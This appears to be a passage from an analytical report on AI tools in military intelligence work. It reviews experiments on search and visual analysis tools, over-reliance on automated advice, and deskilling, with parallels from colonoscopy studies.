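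The media historian Lisa Gitelman made a broader argument in the title of a 2013 book she edited, *“Raw Data” Is an Oxymoron*. Someone always has to decide what to record and in what form, so even the first photograph of the barracks isn't strictly raw.

Activity-based intelligence, which Letitia Long promoted as NGA's director in 2013, shows how the available instruments can shape that decision. Its advocates reasoned that where friends and enemies look alike, enemies reveal themselves by their actions, and that motion is the first sign of action. Suchman points out that this reduces activity to movement, and movement to changes between video frames, which software is good at measuring. At the barracks, a lorry delivering beds would count as activity, but a nurse vaccinating thirty infants indoors would not.

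Taken strictly, the argument applies to every observation, including a refugee's memory, so it doesn't help an analyst decide which data to distrust. The argument is more useful if "raw" just means "earlier in the chain". An analyst with the original picture can ask questions that can't be answered from the map symbol. The 2016 standards reflected this by requiring the target folder to keep drone video and tactical reports that the database could not hold.

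### One source on three screens

Reports corroborate one another only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a building is a barracks. Suppose also that a report calling it a barracks is three times as likely to appear if it is one as if it is not. One report raises the odds to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. Three independent reports raise them to 27:1, or about 96%. But if two of the three reports copy the third, the odds should stay at 3:1. On ODNI's scale, an analyst who misses the copying will write "almost certain" when she should write "likely".

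An old database entry that labels a building as a barracks can easily produce this mistake. A map tool takes its label from the entry, a language model summarises the entry for a briefing, and engineers use the database to train a detector that then marks the building as a barracks. All three outputs agree because of one decision made years ago. If someone revises the entry's remark based on the briefing, the entry also gets a new date.

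Reviewers can have the same problem. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's sample entry, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both approve the target. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had checked its own sources, but much weaker evidence if both had only read the same folder.

Human sources have always repeated one another, and two agents may report the same story because they heard it from the same person. Such reports often contain clues to their shared origin, such as the same misspelling or odd phrase. Software that standardises names and summarises texts can remove those clues, and it can produce copies far faster than people do.

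Separate sources can also depend on the same kind of software. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye et al., 2020) gives a fictional example in which three sources support the conclusion that a ship was in the United States: its own transponder, a shipping news source and a tweet. If the user excludes the transponder, the other two still support the conclusion. But the same kind of software extracted the names from both texts, and if the user also excludes that step, the conclusion has no support.

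### What people leave unrecorded

Human reporting is pre-processed too. A soldier who passes the barracks on patrol decides what to mention, and usually nobody records what he left out. Nor can anyone rerun the patrol with a more attentive soldier. But a machine can log its threshold, the marks it rejected and the rule it used to merge records, and an engineer can then lower the threshold and see whether the third vehicle appears.

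Common formats also help. In Hendrix's (2026) interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson describes how poor record-keeping about roadside bombs infuriated Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day. He had been working with analogue records. If entries list their sources and dates in the same order, an analyst can compare two entries and notice that one relies on a much older picture. The conflicting locations in the sample entry are easy to spot because both remarks are in the same record.

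These advantages depend on complete logs. Friedman and colleagues warn that if a program records its steps badly, their method becomes unusable or even misleading. They had not yet tested it with users. A log also covers only what happens inside the system, so it would not reveal that the shipping news source and the tweet had relied on the same port official.

Generative AI makes checking harder. *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that it is difficult to verify the provenance of data and the reliability of information with such systems. It adds that neither the Defense Department nor allied militaries publish the details needed to assess whether their systems for predicting threats and targeting are valid. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that generative models change constantly and that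 a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release. An engineer who wants to repeat a step from last month may therefore need to find the old model first.

Kane and Chaudhry also report that US Central Command used Maven with a language model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. At that scale, a faulty merging rule or shared filter could repeat one error across many entries. The person looking at the result may not be an analyst. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI directly to operations.

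## Experiments on search and visual analysis tools

Critics such as Suchman argue from documents and past operations, which can't show how a particular search tool affects the person using it. Few researchers have run experiments on intelligence tasks to measure that effect, even over an hour or two. Three studies, from 2001, 2009 and 2025, gave people a set of reports, a question and a deadline, which is fairly close to an analyst's job. The tools range from keyword search to a language model that answers questions.

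### Professional analysts and the Ariane 501 failure

An American analyst once had 24 hours to report everything known about the command structures of a country that no analyst had been monitoring. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated that he could scan 15,000 in a day. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes his case and an experiment that put other analysts in a similar position. The US Air Force Research Laboratory issued a first account of the work, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, in 1999, so the search software dates from the late 1990s.

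Ten professional analysts with 7 to 30 years' experience had to explain when and why the European Space Agency had lost a new rocket in 1996, and what the immediate effects were. The rocket, the first Ariane 5, exploded about 30 seconds after lift-off on flight 501. Engineers had reused software from the slower Ariane 4, and the figure for horizontal velocity grew too large for the program to hold. All the analysts had some related knowledge, but none could answer fully without searching.

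The analysts searched a collection of about 2,000 documents from the press and trade journals. Roughly 60% dealt with the accident's causes or effects, and the researchers judged nine documents the most useful. The analysts could type keyword queries, browse the results by title and date, and paste passages into a text file. They thought aloud while two researchers watched, then gave a spoken briefing. Patterson and colleagues excluded two of the ten analysts from their results. One had researched the loss of a different satellite, and the other wouldn't finish without a printer because he compared documents on paper.

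The remaining eight analysts all searched in much the same way. If a query returned too many documents, they added a keyword or a date limit and did not try different words. One analyst got 725 results for the European Space Agency, cut them to 419 by excluding everything before June 1996, and never typed another keyword. Another required each document to contain a word beginning with "destr" or "explo" and also a word beginning with "fail". This search would have missed a report that the rocket had exploded if the report contained no word beginning with "fail". The final lists held between 22 and 419 documents. The analysts opened between 4 and 29 of them, and each based his briefing mainly on one to four.

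All eight analysts missed some of the nine best documents without knowing it. Across the eight analysts, there were 72 chances to find one of these documents. According to the paper's table, the final queries returned 43 of the 72, and the analysts opened 14. The queries therefore missed 29, and the analysts left another 29 unopened after seeing only a title and a date. (The paper's text gives six as the number one analyst opened, while its table gives two, but the losses at both steps are large with either figure.) One analyst's query returned eight of the nine, but the twelve documents he opened included none of them.

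Titles were a poor guide to a document's value. "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the best documents, while "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short, uninformative abstract. An analyst who chose badly by title could have recovered by opening more of the list, but he could not have seen from the screen what his query had excluded.

The researchers then compared the four analysts who had relied on at least one of the nine best documents with the four who had relied on none. The two groups had almost the same average experience. Those who relied on a best document had spent 78 minutes on average and opened 22 documents, against 32 minutes and 7 documents for the others. Patterson and colleagues checked each briefing against 20 topics. The analysts who relied on a best document said nothing false. The other four made six false statements between them, although one of the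 four made none. The briefings differed much less in how much they covered: on average, nine topics correct against seven and a half. (The paper prints an average of 11 for the better-informed group, but the four scores it lists average 9.)

Some of the false statements came from assumptions. One analyst said that insurance would pay for the four scientific satellites on board, as it often does, but they were uninsured. Others repeated a mistake in a source. Two analysts read the same misleading article on why the rocket had swivelled. One accepted its explanation. The last document he opened contradicted it, but he was reading for something else and gave no sign of noticing. The other saw that the article conflicted with a later, more authoritative one and chose the correct explanation.

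Outdated information was the hardest to catch. Just after the explosion, a scientist on the satellite project told reporters that the project was over. Within a month there was talk of rebuilding one satellite, and seven months after the accident the plan was to rebuild all four. An analyst who had opened only seven documents reported that the project was over. Checking a second independent source would not have helped him if that source was equally old. The same could easily happen with the old entry for the barracks, since every early report might correctly say that soldiers live there.

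Patterson and colleagues think persistence best explains the difference between the groups, and they found little support for nine other explanations. But the analysts decided for themselves when to stop, so the study can't separate the effect of reading more from the effect of being careful. It also had no second tool for comparison. Its strength is showing that experienced professionals missed most of the best evidence even when nobody else had filtered the material.

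The software did influence the participants in one respect, because each new query erased their window arrangement and the record of which documents they had opened and marked. Some said aloud that they ought to search again, but then didn't. This fits the theory of information foraging, since a new search would have made them lose their place.

### Jigsaw and the hidden plot

Jigsaw is a visual analytics system that makes it easier to take a second look at documents. It picks out the people, places and organisations in a set of documents and uses linked lists, graphs and clusters to show which of them occur together. Clicking on a name brings up the documents that contain it, so the user can explore without thinking of a search term. In *Evaluating Visual Analytics Systems for Investigative Analysis*, Kang, Görg and Stasko (2009) compared Jigsaw, which Görg and Stasko had helped develop,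 with simpler methods.

Sixteen graduate students at Georgia Tech each had 90 minutes to find a fictional terrorist plot in 50 short reports, which the researchers had adapted from an exercise at a military intelligence college. Twenty-three reports contained information about the plot, an attack on American airports with surface-to-air missiles. The other 27 described unrelated suspicious activity, such as a cocaine seizure near Tampa. The students listed the people, places and events involved and wrote a short account of the threat. Two raters compared the lists with a model solution, taking off a point for each wrong item, and graded each account from 1 to 7. Lists and accounts counted equally towards a score out of 100.

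| What the student had | Four students' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Printed reports | 23, 24, 65, 87 | 50 |
| Text files and keyword search | 29, 42, 62, 67 | 50 |
| Keyword search and highlighted names | 15, 29, 52, 81 | 44 |
| The full Jigsaw system | 58, 75, 90, 95 | 80 |

The gap is large, but each row covers only four people, and one student using paper did better than two of the four Jigsaw users. Kang and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they thought the numbers were too small. The Jigsaw users also had a training video three days earlier and half an hour of practice just before they started. This may have prepared them better for this kind of problem, though the training did not cover the plot.

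Students with the same tool often worked quite differently. Kang and colleagues sorted them by strategy after watching the recordings. Six skimmed everything and then went back to whatever looked relevant. Three read each report closely from the start. Another three began with search terms of their own, such as "terrorist", and read mainly what came up. The last four read a few reports until they found a promising clue and then followed it. The individual scores can be regrouped to compare students who used the same strategy with and without Jigsaw:

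| Strategy | Average without Jigsaw | Average with Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Skim everything, then return to details | 61 (5 students) | 75 (1 student) |
| Read every report closely from the start | 35 (3 students) | No students |
| Start from one's own keywords | 22 (2 students) | 58 (1 student) |
| Find a clue and follow it | 62 (2 students) | 93 (2 students) |

Where a comparison was possible, Jigsaw users did better on average than other students who used the same strategy, which is some evidence that the tool itself helped. But most of these averages come from one or two people, and the researchers classified the students' strategies afterwards. The tool may also have influenced which strategy students used, since none of the four Jigsaw users chose to read closely from the start.

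The student who scored 95 and the student who scored 15 each read 31 of the 50 reports. The low scorer could search by keyword and see names highlighted, but he did not have the full Jigsaw system. He started with a search for al-Qaeda, made 61 queries, and after an hour was still searching for terms unrelated to the plot. The high scorer used Jigsaw, and his first six search terms were also unhelpful. He then noticed other names and places turning up repeatedly, changed his approach, and read all 23 relevant reports. Kang and colleagues thought participants often developed "tunnel vision", and that the displays helped Jigsaw users find a better starting point.

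Highlighting names without showing the connections between them seems to have been less useful. Students with this version averaged 58.5 queries each, compared with 23 for those with ordinary text files and search, but they took few notes and had the lowest average score. In every setting, the students who did well had spent a lot of time arranging what they found by date, place or person. Copying facts out without arranging them didn't help much.

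Two Jigsaw users used the graph of connections to review a theory they already held. One described this as "more confirmation rather than fact finding". The case for visual analytics in *Illuminating the Path* rested partly on the hope that displays would keep rival explanations in view. A graph that people consult to confirm a theory doesn't do this unless it sometimes shows them they are wrong. Kang and colleagues did not measure whether Jigsaw helped anyone drop a mistaken theory sooner.

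The exercise also left out judging the credibility of sources, which is a large part of an analyst's job. The expanded account, *How can Visual Analytics Assist Investigative Analysis?* (2011), compares the students with professional analysts whom Chin and colleagues had observed. The professionals also grouped documents and drew lines between related facts, but they constantly judged how credible each source was. The students took every report as true, which did them little harm in this exercise. An analyst working on the barracks would have to ask whether a report of soldiers was old, mistaken or planted, and couldn't tell that from a line between two names on a chart.

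### Soldiers with and without deepCOM

The German demonstrator deepCOM goes further than Jigsaw because its search returns an answer with references, while Jigsaw leaves users to find the answer in the documents. Nitzl and colleagues tested deepCOM in a randomised experiment with 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security. They had to exclude one for technical reasons, which left 14 soldiers with the AI functions and 15 without, all aged between 20 and 33.

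The subject was the poison gas attack of 4 April 2017 on Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held Syrian town, where sarin killed at least 86 people. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said an ordinary bomb had hit an insurgent gas store or factory. The soldiers had 50 news articles, all containing the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing (in stock market news, for instance), and a third were unrelated to it.

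Both groups used the same screen. The soldiers with AI could ask whole questions, read automatic summaries, and see names, places and dates in colour. The control group could search by keyword and see the opening words of each paragraph. Everyone spent 25 minutes answering questions in a few key points, citing at least one source for each answer, so that nobody could score by guessing or from memory. In the last five minutes they rated how likely various statements were and how confident they felt in their ratings.

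Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, and their answers served as the marking standard. The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and the control group 11.5 (p ≈ 0.007). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Nitzl and colleagues then compared the two groups on each kind of question, and the table below gives the p-values.

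| Kind of question | Points with AI | Points without AI | p-values of the separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and factual (two tasks) | 7.1 | 4.6 | 0.002 and under 0.001 |
| Factual, with longer answers (two tasks) | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.061 and 0.053 |
| Argumentative (three tasks) | 5.7 | 4.1 | 0.365, 0.219 and 0.378 |

The tool's benefit is clear for short questions, where a typical answer was "between 100 and 400". Nitzl and colleagues also count the longer factual answers as a success, but only by accepting p-values up to 0.1. They found no reliable benefit for the argumentative questions, and conclude that the tool helps less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

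That conclusion is plausible, and it agrees with Symon and Tarapore's expectation that software would help more with "what" than with "why", but the experiment supports it only weakly. The soldiers with AI still did better on the argumentative questions, and a study of 29 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Two of the three argumentative tasks also came late in the session, when both groups were running out of time.

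The soldiers with AI also gave probability ratings that were somewhat closer to the experts' (p = 0.047). For example, almost all the experts thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most soldiers with AI agreed, while the control group on average rated it "unlikely". On NATO's scale, "highly unlikely" means less than 10% and "unlikely" means 10–40%.

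The scores measured agreement with seven experts, who could be wrong, particularly about an event that governments dispute. The experts' answers also set the maximum score. On two questions the soldiers with AI averaged 100% of the experts' standard, and the marking could not have shown whether any of them had found something the experts missed.

Their confidence did not rise with their scores. On a scale from 1 to 3, the soldiers averaged 2.02 overall and the experts 2.38, and confidence did not differ significantly between soldiers with and without AI. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the short deadline left everyone worried about unread sources. If so, the soldiers were right to worry, and it would have been more troubling if the tool had made them more confident without giving them time to check.

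Two of the questions had no positive answer in the articles. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American missile strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "None". The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and the correct answer was "Nothing". The AI search got both wrong because it always finds some passage that could serve as an answer. Yet the soldiers with AI outscored the control group on every question but one, so they must have done better on at least one of these two. This suggests that some of them checked the AI's answers.

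This weakness matters a great deal in intelligence, where often no report mentions what an analyst is looking for. If she asks which army unit now occupies the old barracks, and none does, this kind of search may well name the last unit that lived there and cite a genuine report for the wrong answer.

Other errors were easier to spot. Three soldiers had planned to use the coloured labels to find useful articles, but gave up when they saw that the software had labelled people as places. The group rated the labels as average for military analysis and the summaries well above average. These ratings and the low scores for highlighted names in the Jigsaw study suggest that marking names in a text helps little by itself. The experiment can't confirm this, because the soldiers had all three AI functions at once.

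Nitzl and colleagues' comparison of working times doesn't support their further suggestion that AI may save time. The experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average and the soldiers 30 minutes, but the experts had no time limit, while a timer stopped both the soldiers and the control group after 30 minutes. To measure time saved, the researchers would have had to let both groups work until they reached the same standard.

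There are other reasons for caution. All the participants were students, so experienced analysts might gain less from the tool, or more, as Nitzl and colleagues assume. The experiment used only one scenario, with so few articles that a person could get through them by keyword search in reasonable time. One author, Sascha Krstanovic, worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper declares no commercial relationship that could be a conflict of interest. These limitations don't invalidate the result on factual questions, but a team with no link to the industry should repeat the experiment.

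### Newer work with language models

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which working intelligence analysts search with and without a current language model. The nearest recent experiment tests a different skill, telling real images from AI-generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 analysts recruited through a laboratory at North Carolina State University made 2,544 such judgements, and training made them better at it. The study shows that researchers can recruit enough professionals for a controlled experiment, which Kang and colleagues had thought extremely difficult.

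Studies of software that drafts reports are still small. *SmartBook* (2023) describes a system that writes situation reports for analysts. The researchers recruited ten military personnel with one to ten years of experience writing such reports. A group that small can identify problems in a draft, but can't establish how often an analyst would miss an error in it.

Evidence from neighbouring professions is mixed. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after an AI platform began supplying them with additional information. A machine-learning model that made its own forecasts showed no significant decline, which suggests that the information was sound and that the analysts had trouble absorbing it. The study was not a randomised trial, and earlier research had found that generative AI improved financial analysts' accuracy. Still, the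 result is a reason not to judge a tool by how much it delivers, as NGA's director did when he counted the extra imagery that computer vision had helped his analysts to sort.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, ran a much larger experiment, with 991 forecasters. Some used a language model designed to give good forecasting advice, and others used one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both groups were more accurate than a control group, which used a less advanced model that offered no numerical predictions. Forecasting is more like the probability ratings in the deepCOM experiment than like a search through conflicting reports.

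People also need a way to check a model's work. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional data analysts do this. The analysts often began by checking the model's procedure, then checked whether the resulting data made sense once they had noticed a problem. An analyst who works in that order may accept a wrong answer if every step looks reasonable. Gu and colleagues give the invented example of a model that is asked how many products customers returned and counts the units instead.

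One American programme is meant to address the weakness that Patterson and colleagues found. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and its *REASON* describes software that would comment on a draft report and point the analyst to evidence she had not considered. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes a plan for nearly four years of development, with a separate team testing the results and no guarantee of success. The analyst would search first, so she would have formed her own view before seeing the software's suggestions.

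### Who controlled the search

The Ariane analysts wrote every query themselves and decided which documents to open, but they opened only about a fifth of the documents the researchers considered the best evidence. Full control of a search therefore does not guarantee good results. It is also fairer to compare software with a tired professional who has narrowed her list to 184 titles and opens seven of them than with a perfect reader.

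Tools change what people read, even when every document remains available. In the Jigsaw study, all eight students with paper or plain text files went through all 50 reports, but only two of the eight with highlighted names or the full system did so. One would expect this kind of effect from the sensemaking loop and the effort it involves. Whether skipping reports helped depended on where the tool led the students. Those with highlighting alone did no better than those with paper, while the two best Jigsaw users skipped mostly reports that didn't matter. deepCOM made more of the choice for its users by selecting the passage and putting the answer first. Soldiers with half an hour to spend scored higher overall with it, even though it gave a false answer to both questions that had no answer to find.

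In all three studies, though, a suspicious user could have bypassed the tool and read the original documents. Analysts can't always do that when a system has already discarded or merged reports. None of the researchers tested a filter that favours one side of a question, like the hypothetical one that dropped most of the reports contradicting the barracks label. A test would have to remove some of the contrary evidence from some people's results and see who noticed.

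## Experiments on over-reliance and skill loss

Researchers measure over-reliance by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. These experiments don't measure loss of skill, which is a separate problem. A skilled analyst can still over-rely on a tool, and an unskilled recruit may reject every label it produces because he distrusts computers. Psychologists call the recruit's error algorithm aversion, which means preferring one's own judgement to a machine's even when the machine is more reliable.

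Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents from 2003 in which the automatic tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles failed and operators habitually relied on the automatic settings. The accidents killed three people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

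### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and said whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was seven or ten seconds.

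In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They chose all of this at random, including whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (having heard or read about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after advice from the AI.

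| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a middling background in AI, near the average score, were the most easily swayed. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate how much they know. The differences between knowledge levels were fairly small, though, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable rests on only the 25 people who answered both quiz questions correctly.

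A bigger problem is that changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who first answered "enemy", received correct advice and changed to "friend" used the adviser well. The participants were also very bad at the task. In practice they got an average of 2.65 rounds out of five right, compared with 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. People who are almost guessing lose little by taking advice, so their willingness to take it is weak evidence of how an expert would behave.

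One result comes closer to measuring how well participants used advice. Among those who had done badly in practice, participants who knew a lot about AI improved their answers nearly 70% of the time when they changed them, compared with only about half the time for those who knew little. Knowledge of AI may have helped them choose which advice to take, although the experiment doesn't show how.

### Cadets given the same task

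In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

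Those percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The real gap between the groups may be wider, because people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice had nothing to change, and that probably happened more often among the public.

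The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than over-reliance. But advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of anyone's first answers, however good the person is. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes roughly 520 rounds with advice, including about 260 in which the advice contradicted the cadet. Kahn and colleagues count 516 rounds, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to treat a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer as rejecting good advice.

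Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but they were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries.

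If the cadets' skill at the task protected them, deskilling would make over-reliance more likely, because an analyst who lost the ability to recognise a barracks would also be easier to mislead about one. The larger survey gives this some support. Participants with a perfect practice score changed their answers 18% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

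The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "well-tested" adviser was no better, although the cadets' behaviour was sensible given what they had been told. A reassuring description can evidently make people rely more on a tool even when the tool has not improved.

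An analyst's risk could be higher than the cadets' results suggest, for two reasons. Everyone in the experiment gave an answer before receiving advice, whereas an analyst who opens a marked image sees the software's label before she has formed a view. Kahn and colleagues also point out that they could measure only wrong actions taken on advice, not failures to act because the machine raised no alert. An analyst could make the second kind of error by overlooking an ambulance that a detector left unmarked.

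The aircraft adviser was also wrong about half the time, which no agency would accept in a real tool. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate detector would make fewer mistakes, but analysts might catch a smaller share of them.

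### Moderate trust in a planning tool

Experienced officials in an earlier American exercise reported much more cautious attitudes. Kott, Hansberger and colleagues (2015) describe tests of COMPOEX, a set of planning tools from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment*. The software simulated how a country's politics, economy and security might respond to a plan for an international intervention. The exercise took place in October 2007, so it provides no evidence about attitudes to current AI.

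Ten planners with civilian-agency experience and fifteen with military experience spent a week learning the tools and then a week planning. They answered 13 questions about their trust in the simulation models, and their ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. Kott and colleagues concluded that the planners neither over-trusted nor distrusted the models. The planners considered the models much more useful for exploring possibilities than for making predictions.

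The ratings do not fully support the conclusion about trust. Moderate trust is appropriate only if the model is moderately good, and nobody could check how good its predictions were because the plan was hypothetical.

People can also rely heavily on a tool while describing their trust in it as moderate. Planners using COMPOEX examined more than 400 possible actions in less than ten days, while a comparable staff without it examined 150 in more than two months. In an earlier experiment in the series, teams with the tools identified up to 313 significant effects of a plan, and a team working by hand found between 10 and 44 unfavourable ones. Nobody can check 313 predicted effects by hand in the time available. The researchers chose not to judge the quality of those teams' plans, so it is unclear whether the longer list contained more insight or merely more output.

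Experts had disagreed about the causes of the conflict in the 2007 exercise, so the team modelled both views and ran the plans through each. This could have encouraged caution, because planners who see the same plan turn out differently under two models have good reason not to treat either result as a forecast.

Neither COMPOEX nor the aircraft adviser was a language model. The aircraft adviser gave only a verdict, whereas a language model can also give reasons and references, which might make its errors easier to check or more convincing. Soldiers with deepCOM scored higher, which is encouraging, but a group's average can obscure how many people copied one of deepCOM's false answers. A direct test of over-reliance would record each analyst's view before and after seeing the model's answer, and include some answers the researchers knew to be false.

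### What a test of skill loss needs

Researchers have to test people without a tool to find out whether it has weakened their skills. An analyst with a good detector may find more vehicles than she ever did alone, even while her own ability declines, and nobody would notice until the detector failed. Researchers also need her unaided score from before she had the tool, since a poor score now might mean only that she was never good at the task.

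They need a comparison group as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts working unaided find 80% of the vehicles in a set of images in January. After six months with a detector, they find 70% unaided. A second group, which never had the detector, goes from 80% to 75% over the same months, perhaps because the July images were cloudier. The estimated effect of the detector is the difference between the two changes:

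(70 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −5 percentage points

Without the second group, the researchers would have attributed a fall of ten points to the detector. They should also assign the detector at random, because managers might otherwise give it to the weakest or most enthusiastic analysts.

The timing of the unaided test also matters, because people who are used to the tool may search less carefully on days without it even though they still have the skill. A further test some weeks after the tool is removed can help distinguish this habit from skill loss. The table assumes the researchers have already subtracted any change in the comparison group.

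| Unaided score while the tool is still in regular use | Unaided score weeks after its removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Recovers | People relaxed because they expected help, or relearned the skill quickly |
| Falls | Stays low | They lost the skill |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Any loss was too small for the test to detect |

This design would still miss people who never acquire a skill, because they have no earlier score for comparison. To detect this failure to learn, researchers would have to train some recruits with the tool and others without it, then test both groups unaided.

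### Doctors before and after AI

Colonoscopy is a close parallel to imagery analysis. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

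Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had spent almost 28 years in the profession on average. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

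The study measured doctors' unaided performance before and after AI was introduced, but it had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout. Other changes during the same period could therefore have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried because they were busier, or the change in patients may have meant there were fewer adenomas to find.

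Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, notes in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Zhou also questions whether the selection of patients after AI was introduced was fully random. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues themselves say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

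The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which was lower than their unaided rate before they had the software, though the difference could be chance. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. The doctors may have seen no such gain because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become less careful whether or not the software was on.

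Budzyń and colleagues draw a different inference from these figures, that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Many trials have compared examinations with and without AI and found that it improves detection, but the difference would be inflated if exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. But the same error could occur in intelligence. If an agency introduced a detector and then tested analysts with and without it, the agency would count any unaided skill they had lost by using it as part of the detector's benefit.

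*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
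|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved significantly with the software, but neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided results fell. On that reading, the doctors had relaxed because they were used to having help, and became vigilant again when it ended.

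Two older experiments, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. In the other, doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

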